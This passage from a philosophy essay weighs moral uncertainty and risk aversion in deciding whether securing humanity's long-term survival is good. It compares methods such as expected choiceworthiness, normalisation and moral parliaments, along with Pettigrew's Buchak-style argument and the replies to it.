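The theory and the facts are the same in both rows. The first row fits someone who thinks total utilitarians greatly underestimate how bad suffering is, and the second fits someone who thinks they greatly overestimate how important happiness is. Some people who hold this theory will recognise themselves in one description, but others may see no difference between the two. Greaves and Ord mention a subjectivist position on which everyone must settle on some rate of exchange, but many rates are reasonable. On this view, two people with the same credences could reasonably disagree about whether survival is worth securing.

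Another remedy is to normalise the theories, rescaling them so that each has equal influence. One method makes the distance between the best and worst options the same for every theory. If survival and extinction are the only options, s is then 1 and the threshold is 50%, whatever the future holds. Mogensen notes that a related method, equalising the spread of each theory's scores across the available options, also stops one theory from overpowering another when there are only two options.

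However, irrelevant options can change the answer. Suppose we add a third option, a future of the same size in which half the people are miserable. On the total view it scores zero, the same as extinction. On the strict reading it scores −250 billion, so the 500 million units of misery in the ordinary future become tiny by comparison. The threshold rises from 50% to 99.8%, although nobody wants the third option. We could avoid this by normalising over every possible option, but it is hard to say what that set contains.

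### Favourite theories and moral parliaments

You could avoid comparing units by acting on the theory you find most plausible. MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue against this rule in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, and Greaves and Ord list several problems with it. If your favourite theory has only 10% of your credence, you might choose an option that you are 90% sure is much worse than another. The verdict also depends on how you divide up the theories. Suppose you have 40% credence in the total view, 30% in the strict reading and 30% in the offsetting reading. The total view is your favourite, unless you count the other two as versions of one theory, the asymmetry, which then has 60%.

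A moral parliament is an imaginary assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates negotiate about how you should act. Delegates for the total view care about survival above all, and might offer delegates for the strict reading most of your donations in return for not opposing efforts to ensure it. This method doesn't require comparing units of value across theories, but the result depends on the assembly's rules. If a bare majority can decide everything, the parliament is little different from following the theory you find most plausible.

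The next table gives the verdicts for someone with 55% credence in the momentary version, strictly read, and 45% in the total view.

| Method | Verdict on survival |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, with suffering scored equally on both | favours it, because 55% is below 83% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, with suffering counting fifty times as much on the momentary version | opposes it, because 55% is above 9% |
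| Normalising over two options | opposes it, because 55% is above 50% |
| Favourite theory | opposes it |
| Moral parliament | probably a bargain that accepts survival and spends heavily on reducing suffering |

Someone who has decided how much credence to give each theory therefore still needs a view about how to combine those credences, and the methods for doing so are as disputed as the theories.

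### Should moral doubt guide choice at all?

Some philosophers think that what you should do depends on which moral theory is true, whether or not you can know it, so there is no need to combine the verdicts of different theories. A doctor who gives the wrong drug because someone mislabelled the bottle has an excuse, but someone who tortures prisoners because he sincerely believes they deserve it doesn't seem to have one. Moral mistakes may therefore not excuse people in the way factual mistakes do.

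Greaves and Ord call this position singularly unhelpful to people who are unsure. That seems right, but its defenders needn't claim that it helps them. They can say that if the strict reading is true, people who protect the future as a compromise between theories act wrongly, just as people who were certain of the total view would. The defenders may be asking which act is right, while Greaves and Ord may be asking how a thoughtful person should choose without knowing that.

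The rule may give extreme theories too much power. If the future would contain even one life below a lexical threshold, s has no finite value, and any credence in the threshold view counts decisively against survival. But other theories with unlimited stakes could favor survival, and then the rule gives no clear answer.

Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun shouldn't govern anyone's choices. They think the total view is different because it deserves at least 1% credence and its verdicts on extinction are not repugnant. The first point also applies to the strict reading, since serious philosophers have defended something close to it, but the second doesn't, because most people find it repugnant to welcome human extinction. Someone who accepts the strict reading will reply that this reaction is part of what is in dispute.

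### A second route, through risk aversion

Someone who is certain that happy lives are valuable might still rank extinction above survival because they dislike risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, starts from the total view, counting only people, and imagines four possible futures. The value of each future is given in years of life at an extraordinarily high level of welfare.

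| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Middling | about 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so survival has a far higher expected value than extinction. Pettigrew then replaces expected value with a theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which people may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In the version he uses, the best outcome's weight is its probability raised to the power k. The worst outcome's weight is 1 minus the kth power of the probability of doing better. If k is 1, the weights are ordinary probabilities. If k is 1.5, the happy future's weight is about 3 in 100 million and the miserable future's is about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future then gets nearly five times the weight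 of the happy one, and extinction comes out ahead.

This requires only moderate caution. A birdwatcher whose level of caution is k = 1.5 would be about equally happy with a guarantee of seeing 35 new species and an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Pettigrew takes no position on whether we should accept the conclusion or give up one of its assumptions.

Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't cautious should reach the same verdict. In his example, a climber is leading eight people up a dangerous mountain. Five would want to press on and three would rather go down, but she can't ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because we should give extra weight to the more cautious people our choices affect. He thinks future people will probably be cautious on the whole.

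Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, instead explain the climbing case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also think that deferring to future people's attitudes to risk is unworkable, because our choices affect who those people are. Suppose a woman could have a child now, who might be very happy or very unhappy and would grow up to be cautious. Or she could have a different child later, who would certainly be satisfied and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk would favour her having made the other choice. Mogensen adds that a person who might never exist has no welfare level in the outcomes where they don't exist, so the gamble has no defined value from that person's point of view.

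Despite these replies, the argument still applies to people who are themselves cautious. Mogensen responds that extinction is risky too. An AI system that killed us might go on to do something terrible, and we can predict our own values more easily than its values. We also don't know how much happiness or suffering the rest of the universe contains, and this uncertainty affects cautious people's choices even when they can't change the amount. Suppose you can have 2 units of welfare for certain or an even chance of 1 or 4. With k at 2, the gamble scores 1.75, so you should take the certain 2. Now suppose the world already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The certain option then scores 5.4 and the gamble 5.57, so you should gamble.

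Mogensen applies this to Pettigrew's model. He assumes a 20% chance that the rest of the universe contains 10²⁵ units of net suffering, a 20% chance that it contains as much net happiness, and a 60% chance of neither. Survival is then preferable even with k as high as 21. But he calls these assumptions very crude, and the result depends on a sizeable chance that there is a vast amount of net happiness or suffering elsewhere in the universe. Pettigrew's conclusion would hold again if we were confident of being alone.

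A preference for avoiding risk is also different from a preference for avoiding suffering. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets, with a 30% chance that both become dystopias and a 70% chance that both become utopias. Our planet's civilisation will end either way, but if it ends later, there is a 50% chance that we can first prevent a civilisation from arising on the other planet. If each dystopia is worth −100, each utopia is worth 100 and k is 2, ending sooner scores −2 and ending later scores −15.5, so a cautious total utilitarian prefers ending sooner. On the strict reading, waiting halves the expected misery on the other planet from 30 units to 15, so it is clearly better if no one suffers here in the meantime.

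### What looks good on both kinds of view?

The most practical reply to Pettigrew also helps people who are unsure about the asymmetry. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh observe that extinction is only one way to avoid a long miserable future. If we can lower the probability of such a future by a given amount, it is better to do so by making happy or middling futures more likely than by making extinction more likely, whatever our attitude to risk.

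| Change | Total view | Offsetting reading | Strict reading, whole lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the chance of a mostly happy future | better | neither better nor worse | worse |
| Prevent miserable lives in a future that will exist anyway | better | better | better |
| Make a misaligned AI less likely to create suffering minds | better | better | better |

Someone can support the last two without settling how confident they are in each theory or how to weigh one theory's stakes against another's. The same is true of preventing permanent tyranny and destructive conflict between AI systems, if this doesn't greatly increase the number of people who will live. It is also true of protecting people now alive, unless this also secures a very large future.

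But an action that is good on every view need not have the highest expected choiceworthiness. In the ten-billion future, preventing all ten million miserable lives is worth 500 million units on both the total view and the strict reading. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about 5 billion on the total view and −5 million on the strict reading, or about 2.5 billion on average with equal credence in each. If the two actions cost the same, the rule favors working on survival, despite a 50% chance that this makes things slightly worse.

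The ranking reverses if the future is grimmer. If 40% of the ten billion people would be miserable, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1 billion on the total view and −2 billion on the strict reading, which averages to −0.5 billion. Preventing one in forty of the miserable lives would be worth 5 billion on both. Someone who gives the two views equal credence therefore has to estimate how common misery will be before choosing between the two kinds of work, unless they distrust such calculations enough to prefer whatever is good on every view.
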